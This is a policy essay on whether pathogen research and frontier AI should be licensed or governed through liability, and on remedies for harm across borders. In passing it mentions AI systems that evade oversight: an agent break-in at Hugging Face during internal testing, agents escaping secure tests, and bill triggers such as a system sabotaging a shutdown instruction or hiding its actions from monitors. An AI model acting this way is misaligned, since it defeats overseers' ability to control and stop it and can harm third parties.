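No laboratory or AI company could pay for the harm caused by a pandemic, which is a reason to require permission first in both fields. But a large AI company can easily pay for a break-in at another firm, so the law can rely more on liability for that kind of harm.

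A strong reason to license pathogen research is that a lab that causes an outbreak may escape a lawsuit. For example, nobody has proved which institution caused the 1977 flu outbreak. AI agents leave more evidence, but the people they harm often depend on the developer to disclose it. If someone downloads a model, the developer has no records of what they do with it.

Lawsuits cost money only after somebody claims to have been hurt, while a licensing authority has to examine every applicant, including the many who would never hurt anyone. This expense is a good reason not to license ordinary software. It matters much less with a few hundred pathogen laboratories or a handful of frontier developers, where delay is likely to cost more than the officials' salaries.

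Together, the tests support licensing work on viruses that could cause a pandemic. For AI, they support licensing only the few models that might cause a catastrophe, while the courts would handle everyday harms. Shavell similarly concluded that, in general, liability should be the main way to control ordinary accident risks, and regulation should directly constrain serious hazards to health or the environment.

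### One rule for unequal risks

Shavell (1983) expressed part of this comparison mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. In the model, a regulator can't tell which companies are most dangerous, so it sets one standard of care for all of them. Each company knows how much harm it could do, but cares only about the damages it expects to pay.

In this example, one developer's worst accident would cost $10 billion and another's would cost $490 billion. The yearly chance of an accident is 1% divided by the developer's safety spending in millions of dollars, so spending $10 million leaves a chance of 0.1%. The table shows what each developer would spend, and the total yearly cost of safety and expected harm.

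| Arrangement | Less dangerous developer spends | More dangerous developer spends | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best outcome for society | $10 million | $70 million | $160 million |
| One standard for both | $50 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| Liability, if each is worth $90 billion | $10 million | $30 million | $213 million |
| Liability, if each is worth $250 billion | $10 million | $50 million | $168 million |

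The common standard wastes money on the less dangerous developer and requires too little of the more dangerous one. It is still better than liability if the developers are worth $90 billion, because the more dangerous developer then ignores most of the harm it could do. Liability is better if they are worth $250 billion.

Shavell found that using both regulation and liability is generally best, unless liability gives companies very little reason to be careful. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because companies that expect large damages will do more than it requires. If companies can't pay or rarely face lawsuits, liability won't make them do more than the standard requires. Liability could encourage a frontier developer to prevent a $1 billion accident but do little to encourage it to prevent a $1 trillion one that it couldn't pay for.

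### How a licence works

A licensing law must define the *trigger*, the activity that requires permission. It must also say what evidence the applicant has to provide and whether the authority should grant or refuse the licence if that evidence is inconclusive. The authority can attach conditions to a licence, inspect the licence holder and withdraw the licence.

The US Federal Select Agent Program has all of these. Congress gave the program its present form after someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it.

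| Part of the licence | In the Select Agent Program |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Possessing, using or transferring any of roughly 60 listed pathogens and toxins |
| Evidence | Plans for safety, security and emergencies, and the names of everyone who will have access |
| Burden of proof | The laboratory must satisfy the agency before it starts |
| Conditions | FBI background checks on staff, secure storage, training and records |
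| Inspection | Before registration and normally at least every three years, sometimes without warning |
| Withdrawal | The agency can suspend or cancel the registration, and breaking the rules can lead to fines or prison |

Laboratories must report every theft, loss or release, including an exposure inside the building. The CDC counted 727 reports from 2004 to 2010. Eleven workers caught infections, but as far as anyone knows, none of them died or infected anyone else. The reports are also some of the best evidence about laboratory risk, and Lipsitch and Inglesby based their infection rate on them.

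That evidence depends on laboratories reporting honestly. In 2007 the CDC halted all of Texas A&M University's work with listed agents after a small campaign group, the Sunshine Project, used a public-records request to expose an infection the university hadn't reported. The university paid a $1 million penalty. Registration doesn't guarantee competence either. Over about a decade, a registered army laboratory in Utah sent live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories, wrongly believing it had killed the spores. The program's transfer rules didn't apply to dead anthrax, so they didn't stop the shipments.

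Like the 2012 list of agents for federally funded research, the program's list can miss dangerous microbes. It leaves out the virus that causes COVID-19, although it includes laboratory-made hybrids of that virus and the SARS virus.

The program also controls who has a pathogen much more than which experiments they run. H5N1 was already on the list in 2011, so the Wisconsin laboratory needed permission to keep it. Apart from restricting a few kinds of experiment, the program left others to decide whether anyone should make such a virus spread between mammals. The 2026 federal ban covers such experiments, but only when the government pays for them.

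Licensing made research more expensive too. In 2010 Beatrice Dias and colleagues found that American research on anthrax and Ebola cost two to five times as much per paper after the new laws as before. The extra paperwork may not explain the whole increase, because government funding for the field also rose sharply after 2001, and sudden increases in funding are often hard to spend well.

### What drug approval shows about delay

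Since 1962, companies have had to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it in the United States. Congress tightened the law after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. An FDA reviewer had kept the drug off the American market.

Waiting for permission can also kill people. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that patients had lost no more than about 56,000 years of life to drugs approved under the faster system and later withdrawn as unsafe.

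Officials who approve drugs have a reason to be too cautious. If they approve a harmful drug, they may have to face its victims, but people who die waiting for a good one seldom know that it would have saved them. Hiring enough reviewers reduces the delay without lowering the standard, so the delay depends partly on how much governments choose to spend. But most drug disasters harm the people who take the drug, and doctors can stop prescribing it, whereas someone who releases a contagious virus or publishes a model's weights can't take it back.

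### Should a licence cover training, internal use or release?

Requiring a licence before training could prevent developers from building a dangerous model. But nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it has been trained, so lawmakers need a substitute measure, usually the amount of computing used in training. California's threshold is 10^26 operations. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after a little over two years, a developer could match a model at the threshold with a tenth of the computing and would not need a licence.

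A threshold in dollars, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, would go out of date faster if computing became cheaper. A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but it would then cover many harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Tests of what models can do would better identify the dangerous ones, but a regulator can run them only once a model exists.

Requiring permission for internal use would address accidents like the one at Hugging Face, where OpenAI was mostly testing a model it had not released. But a developer has to run a model to learn whether it is dangerous. A licence could therefore allow small, isolated tests first, and only later allow the developer to run hundreds of agents or connect them to the internet. Because developers run tests constantly, the authority would need staff who could answer requests within days.

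A licence required before release can draw on the most evidence, because the model is finished by then. But it comes too late to prevent theft or an escape during testing. The law would also have to define what counts as a new model. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions about biology, so a definition based only on weights would miss the change that matters most for biological risk.

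If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, a licence can do little good after release, because the authority couldn't realistically license everyone who later modified the model. Before release, the authority would have to judge what the model could do without its safeguards. These are reasons to demand more evidence before publication, but only for the most capable models. For others, a licence would heavily burden independent researchers and protect few people.

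### Powers that governments already have

Under the EU's AI Act, companies can sell general-purpose models without prior approval. A company that trains one with more than 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. If the company thinks its model doesn't belong in this category, it must explain why to the Commission.

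Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, have experts test a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can require new safeguards only if its own evaluation has led to a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk across the EU. The largest fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. At Anthropic's revenue pace in the first half of 2026, 3% would be nearly $1 billion, about a thousand times the largest fine for a first violation in Illinois. But the act generally doesn't apply to research on a model before the developer puts it on the market.

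The American government has blocked access to AI models using a law meant for another purpose. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Export-control law leaves courts little room to review such decisions, so the government can act quickly without proving publicly that a model is dangerous. This speed is useful in an emergency, but the limited review gives companies little protection against a mistaken or vindictive order.

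### What the American proposals would require

The proposal closest to a full licence comes from Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes a system in which federal experts would write safety standards, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. The standards would cover development as well as release, including agents that escape from secure tests, and open models would have separate standards. Developers would have to give auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

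A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, S. 2938, would forbid developers to deploy the largest AI models unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme and handed over the information that officials requested. Developers who broke this rule would be fined at least $1 million a day. They would not have to pass the tests, so the bill would not set a limit on risk. The department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress.

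The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would apply after something had gone wrong. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover systems that used more than $100 million of computing in training and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to be able to slow or stop these systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

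The department would have to determine that a covered incident had occurred before it could issue an order. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers, such as a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitors, or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage that nobody intended. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might restrict one ability before shutting down the whole model. The company would carry out the order, and inspectors could check that it had.

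Anthropic has privately given members of Congress a draft bill that would set a much higher bar for blocking a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that no other federal agency could stop a model's development, deployment or internal use.

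Requiring the government to go to a judge protects developers from arbitrary orders, and a judge can act quickly in an emergency. The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle, because a judge could reasonably find that a disaster with a 0.1% chance of happening, like the $1 trillion one in the invented example, isn't imminent. The draft might also prevent the government from using export controls as it did against Anthropic in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by CNA, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the Frontier Act, which would also let the government halt dangerous models.

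| Measure | What would stop a model | Who has to make the case | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A breach of the rules, or a serious and substantiated risk | The Commission | In force, with enforcement since August |
| Cantwell's framework | No audit showing that it meets federal standards | The developer, through its auditor | An outline published in October |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | The developer's refusal to take part in testing | The developer must supply evidence but need not prove safety | Not law |
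| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already occurred | The Department of Homeland Security | Not law, and in a House committee in late November |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent risk of very large harm | The Commerce Department, before a judge | A private draft |

According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators also drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill before the congressional term ended in January 2027. None of these bills was likely to pass while Republicans led the House. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the Speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against smothering innovation and that President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax.

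As with the flu experiments, the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. If a model's dangers were uncertain, its developer would have to wait under Cantwell's framework but could go ahead under Anthropic's draft. Cantwell's rule suits the few models whose failure could kill millions, but would be excessive for a chatbot that merely gives bad advice.

Neither rule would help unless it covered the dangerous activity, such as the internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured tests and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The EU act probably wouldn't have applied to the test either. Anthropic's draft covers internal use, but the break-in was not close to its threshold of $1 billion in damage. Only Cantwell's standards for secure testing seem likely to have covered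 the test, and her outline doesn't explain how officials would enforce them before a system's release.

### Does licensing protect the companies it regulates?

A large company can spread the cost of an application over more sales than a small one can, so a licence may protect it from competition. Most of the proposals address this by exempting small developers. But an exemption based on revenue also exempts a well-funded newcomer with a dangerous model and no sales. Anthropic's June framework, on which it based its draft, would close that gap by also covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

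The authority may also come to serve the industry, a problem called *regulatory capture*. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An agency can also come to depend on a company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI authority would also be tempted to rely on developers' staff, because developers employ so many of the experts.

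Paying the authority's staff more, publishing the reasons for its decisions and limiting staff moves to jobs with developers would help. Developers already set most of their own limits, but a weak authority could still be worse than none if its approval reassured the public or helped developers in court.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes another objection from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He fears that companies would meet the government's standard and then stop competing on safety. Shavell's model suggests keeping companies liable even after they meet the standard, but this remedy works only for harm they could pay for.

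### Delay and work that moves abroad

Reason also blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry. The invented example gives a rough idea of how long a review could take before it did more harm than good. The $80 million precaution is worth a net $420 million to society. If the project brings $2 billion of benefits a year and each month of delay loses a month of them, a review that makes the developer take the precaution is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about two and a half months. If the review also stops some projects that should never go ahead, it can reasonably take longer. A deadline would help, but the law must state what happens when officials miss it, because automatic approval would put the risk on the public and automatic refusal would let a slow office block good work.

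Developers may also move. A laboratory that can't get permission in one country can try another, and so can a company that needs a licence to train a model. A licence requirement for releases is harder to escape, because a foreign developer still needs permission to sell in the country that imposes it. Differences between American states create a smaller version of the problem. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal framework should replace state laws because differing state rules are costly and confusing. One national rule would be simpler, but a weak one would remove stronger protection in states like Illinois.

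### When an approved project causes harm

An authority that approves a project has looked at the danger and allowed it, so it shares responsibility for the result, but it rarely has to pay. In 1984 the US Supreme Court rejected negligence claims against the government for certifying a Boeing 707 that later caught fire, killing most of the people on board. The law shields the government from liability for officials' policy judgements, including how closely to inspect an aircraft.

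That protection has limits. A baby caught polio from an oral vaccine in 1979, and his family claimed that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving required test data. The Supreme Court let the case continue in 1988 because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory step. A licensing law with clear duties would give victims a better chance of holding the authority to account than one that left decisions to officials' judgement.

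Approval can also weaken a victim's claim against the developer. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's strictest form of approval for medical devices blocks many lawsuits under state law. A year later it decided that approval of a drug's label generally doesn't block such lawsuits.

Economics offers a reason to give companies that meet a safety standard some protection from liability. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) point out that courts make mistakes, and the fear of an unjust verdict can discourage work that would benefit everyone. They conclude that meeting the standard should sometimes end a company's liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Full protection makes more sense for a vaccine maker that keeps little of the benefit it creates than for a company that keeps most of the value of its product.

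Ending a developer's liability when an authority approves its product makes more sense if the authority knew about the danger at the time. But AI developers will often be the first to discover new dangers, after thousands of customers have used a model in ways that no reviewer tried. If approval ended their liability, developers would have less reason to look for those dangers or report them. Developers should therefore stay responsible for what they learn after approval, and the authority should be responsible for acting on their reports.

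## What happens when the people harmed live in another country?

A person harmed by a foreign laboratory or AI company may have no practical way to make it pay. International law requires governments to take care that activities on their territory don't seriously harm other countries, but usually no court can hear a complaint unless the accused government agrees. A treaty on satellites makes states pay for damage on the ground even if nobody proves carelessness. No such treaty covers AI, and for countries without a frontier developer, the main leverage over developers is access to their markets.

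### Why a government might ignore harm abroad

In the invented example, an $80 million precaution prevents $500 million of expected harm. If that harm were spread evenly over the world's population, about 4% of it would fall on people in the United States. An American government that counted only its own residents would therefore value the precaution at $20 million and wouldn't require it. A Dutch government that did the same would value it at $1 million, because the Netherlands has about 0.2% of the world's people.

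The result changes if the harm falls mainly on economic output. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so its share would be about $125 million, enough to justify the precaution. A rich country therefore has some reason of its own to prevent a worldwide disaster, but much less reason to prevent harm that falls mostly on poorer countries. Foreigners can't vote in its elections, and its own citizens get the jobs and much of the tax revenue.

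### A court, a law and something to seize

Suppose an American company's AI agent damages a hospital's systems in Kenya. The hospital could sue in Kenya, but the court might decide it has no power over a company without an office or customers there. If the hospital won but the company had no assets in Kenya, the hospital might have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 obliges its members to enforce many of each other's civil judgments, but the United States has signed and not ratified it. For injuries and property damage, the convention also mainly covers judgments from the country where the defendant lives or acted, which would rarely be the victim's country.

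The hospital could sue in the United States instead, but an American judge can decline a case that another country's courts are better placed to hear. In December 1984 gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the firm that ran the plant, and India sued Union Carbide in New York. In 1986 the judge sent the case to India, where most of the witnesses and evidence were. Union Carbide settled three years later for $470 million, about a seventh of what India had sought. If a dispute concerned how an AI company had trained and monitored its model, the company would have a weaker argument for sending the case abroad, because the records and staff would be in America.

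The victim also needs a law that recognises the claim. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. A patient who gets dangerous advice has a fairly clear claim against the local company, but the American developer's liability is unsettled.

### A smelter in Canada

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to let a tribunal decide the dispute. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the tribunal awarded $78,000 in 1938 for damage since 1932. In 1941 it ruled that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It held Canada responsible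 even though a private company ran the smelter.

The circumstances were unusually favourable because everyone knew where the fumes came from and the governments were friendly with each other. The countries that suffered from the 1977 flu could not have met the test of clear and convincing evidence.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, later set out a general duty of prevention in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). The articles apply to lawful activities that could cause significant harm across a border through their "physical consequences", including activities that very rarely go wrong but would do grave damage if they did. Countries at risk have a right to take part in planning how to manage the danger, but they can't veto the activity.

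These articles fit the ferret experiments well, although a pandemic virus would put nearly every country at risk. They fit AI less well. The articles might cover an agent that shut down a foreign hospital's ventilators, but probably not one that only copied files. If someone in a third country downloaded a model and used it to make a weapon, the developer's home state could argue that the harm came from that person's decision and not from the physical consequences of training the model.

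According to the UN General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006), the Commission wanted governments to turn the articles into a treaty. They haven't done so, but the underlying duty to prevent harm still binds states because the International Court of Justice has recognised it as part of general international law.

### What the state owes and what the company owes

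The state's duty is *due diligence*, or reasonable care. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, explains that this means adopting suitable rules and enforcing them on public and private operators, though it was writing about harm to areas outside any country's jurisdiction, such as the high seas. How much care is enough depends partly on how likely and how severe the harm is. The duty concerns how the state behaved, so harm alone doesn't prove a breach, as McIntyre points out in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle*.

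Suppose a virus escapes from a privately funded American laboratory and kills people in Mexico. If the United States had sensible rules and enforced them, it has met its duty and Mexico has no claim against it, though the laboratory might still owe the victims damages. If the United States had no suitable rules, Mexico could accuse it of failing to prevent the harm, even if the laboratory had been careful. Mexico would have a reasonable argument, since the July 2026 funding ban doesn't cover private money.

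But Mexico would have trouble finding a court that could hear its claim. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both countries have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China hasn't given one. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986 spread radioactive fallout across Europe, no government brought a legal claim against the Soviet Union.

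Governments also disagreed about whether states should pay when they had done nothing wrong. Pemmaraju (2023) writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that Julio Barbosa, who led the Commission's work on the subject, first wanted states to be strictly liable. Critics objected that the activities were lawful. Barbosa then proposed that the company running the activity pay without proof of fault, and that the state pay only if it had failed in its duty of care. After Bhopal, developing countries also worried about being held responsible for foreign companies' plants whose dangers they could not assess.

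The International Law Commission's *Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) put most of the cost on the company that causes the harm. The company should be liable without proof of fault and carry insurance, sometimes backed by an industry fund. If that doesn't cover the loss, its home state should make sure more money is available. American nuclear law is similar, but it only requires the government to consider helping.

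The principles also call for foreign victims to have remedies as good as those of local victims, which would help only if the local remedies were good. An auctioneer in Belgium who lost business when a virus escaped in England would get nothing, like the auctioneers at Guildford. The principles aren't binding, and the General Assembly merely took note of them.

### Three treaties

Governments have accepted firmer obligations for particular dangers, but the treaties differ greatly in what a victim can expect.

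| | Space Liability Convention | Nagoya-Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Falling space objects | Living modified organisms that cross borders | Biological weapons |
| Who must act or pay | The launching state | Whoever controls the organism | Each member must give up such weapons |
| Proof of carelessness | Not needed for damage on the ground | Depends on national law | Not relevant, as it has no compensation scheme |
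| Main weakness | A decision on a claim binds only if both states agree | Many important countries haven't joined | No verification system |

Under the United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), a state is liable for any object, including a private satellite, that it launches, pays someone to launch, or lets someone launch from its territory. The victim's government makes the claim, so an injured farmer doesn't have to sue abroad, though his government may decide that good relations with the other country matter more than his claim. If the two governments can't agree within a year, either one can have a three-member commission consider the claim.

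The Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978. Some of the radioactive debris was dangerous enough to kill. Canada spent about $14 million on the search and clean-up but claimed only $6,041,174.70, according to its statement of claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). *After the Fall* explains that the claim covered only the extra costs of the operation, not what Canada would have spent on staff and equipment anyway. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of the claim and just over a fifth of the total cost, without expressly admitting liability.

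Canada knew the satellite was Soviet, and the Soviet Union admitted it, but payment still took more than three years. A country that suffered an epidemic might never establish who was responsible or receive compensation. This treaty design would still be useful for AI. If the United States had to compensate other countries for harm from American models, it would have to count the whole $500 million in the example, and would have a good reason to require the precaution. It would also want to recover the money from the developer so that taxpayers didn't subsidise the risk.

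The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* (2011) covers damage to biodiversity from genetically modified organisms, taking risks to human health into account. If a modified fish escapes across a border and displaces a native species, whoever controls the fish must inform the authorities, assess the damage and take reasonable steps to contain or repair it. If they don't, the authorities can do the work and charge them for it. Each country decides whether to require insurance, whether to cap the costs, and whether victims must prove fault.

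The protocol took effect in March 2018. On 31 July 2026 it had 55 members, including the European Union, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*. None of the four countries that grow the most genetically modified crops was a member. The United States, Argentina and Canada hadn't joined, and Brazil had signed the protocol but not ratified it. China, Russia and Australia hadn't joined either.

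The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly 190 members, including the United States, China and Russia. Since 1975 it has banned developing and keeping biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Soviet Union joined and secretly kept a huge weapons programme, which the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk helped to expose. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto an investigation.

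Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention is difficult to verify because a laboratory that makes vaccines uses much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons. Negotiations on inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial secrets. Members set up a new working group in 2022. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but no such system appears to be in use. Even a perfect system would do little about accidents, because the convention doesn't forbid them.

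### Missouri's $24 billion judgment

In 2020 the state of Missouri sued China, its Communist Party and several Chinese institutions, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology, over COVID-19. American law generally protects foreign governments from lawsuits, with exceptions for some commercial activities. In January 2024 an appeals court rejected most of Missouri's claims, including those about releasing the virus and hiding how dangerous it was. The only claim it let continue alleged that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment while concealing the danger.

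China didn't take part in the case. In March 2025 a federal judge found that Missouri had presented enough evidence on the hoarding claim and awarded it about $24.5 billion. Most of this came from estimates of lost tax revenue, and the judge tripled the damages under competition law. Because the judgment rests on the hoarding claim, it doesn't establish whether the virus came from a laboratory or make China liable for the pandemic.

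Missouri promised to seize Chinese property. But American law protects embassies and the central bank's own reserves, and generally treats a state-owned company as separate from the state that owns it. Missouri would have to find unprotected property and persuade a court to hand it over. In late 2025 it was asking the State Department to give China formal notice of the judgment, which it needed to do before seizing anything. In December, Missouri disclosed that Wuhan's city government and two of the Chinese institutions it had sued were suing it in Wuhan for about $50 billion over damage to their reputations. Missouri doesn't appear to have collected anything.

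An American victim of a Chinese AI company might do better than Missouri did. A private company doesn't have a government's immunity, and if it sold its services in America, it might have a bank account there to collect from. A victim of a model released by a Chinese government laboratory would face many of the same problems as Missouri.

### What could work for AI

Market access rules can help because they apply before anyone gets hurt. A country can require a foreign developer to accept the jurisdiction of its courts, appoint a local representative and carry insurance before selling a model there. The EU has some rules of this kind. The Commission can order models off the market, and under the new product liability rules a victim of a defective foreign product can claim compensation from its importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU.

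These rules work best for countries with large markets, because a developer will probably comply to avoid losing a fifth of its sales but may leave if it would lose only a thousandth. They also depend on the developer wanting to sell something in the country, so they do little about a virus from a foreign laboratory, an open model that anyone can download, or a foreign DNA supplier with no customers there.

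Talks between the United States and China could reduce the danger at its source. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. A quick warning could matter a great deal, as Canada found when the Soviet Union didn't warn it that a Soviet satellite was about to fall. If the talks led to limits that each side could check, they would also weaken the argument that American developers must hurry because Chinese ones won't stop. But neither government has promised to compensate anyone, and other countries wouldn't receive warnings through a channel between these two.

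Proposals for international liability are much less advanced. Tran considers borrowing from nuclear law and from the scheme that compensated people in poorer countries for serious injuries from COVID-19 vaccines. That scheme didn't require victims to prove fault, which made it useful in countries with weak courts. Tran warns that a similar public fund for AI could let companies keep their profits while taxpayers cover the losses. Financing the fund through a levy on developers would avoid much of that problem. Another useful idea comes from a nuclear treaty in force since 2015, which reserves half of its international fund for victims outside the country where the accident happened.

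Tran doesn't propose a specific institution and thinks rivalry between the leading AI countries makes it hard to agree on one. The space treaty gives some reason for hope, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict liability during the Cold War even though they launched most of the satellites. But they expected to pay for damage from a few pieces of debris, while the worst AI disaster could cost trillions.

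### Countries with no frontier developer

Most countries would bear part of the risk from frontier AI without hosting a company that develops it. Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, but it can at least summon the company's executives to a parliamentary hearing and expect them to come. A small, poor country has less influence and may have few people who can investigate an incident.

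These countries don't all want the same thing. A government that hopes AI will make up for a shortage of doctors may care more about cheap access than about a remote disaster, and strict rules could drive developers away. Such a government could still reasonably want prompt warnings and a fund for any of its people who are harmed, and neither would require it to block any model.

A country whose people are harmed by a foreign developer has few places to ask for protection. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue open to every member, but neither can give orders to a developer or its government. Small countries would probably gain more by setting common conditions for selling AI in all their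 markets, as the EU's members do, because a developer that refused the conditions would lose access to all of those markets instead of just one.
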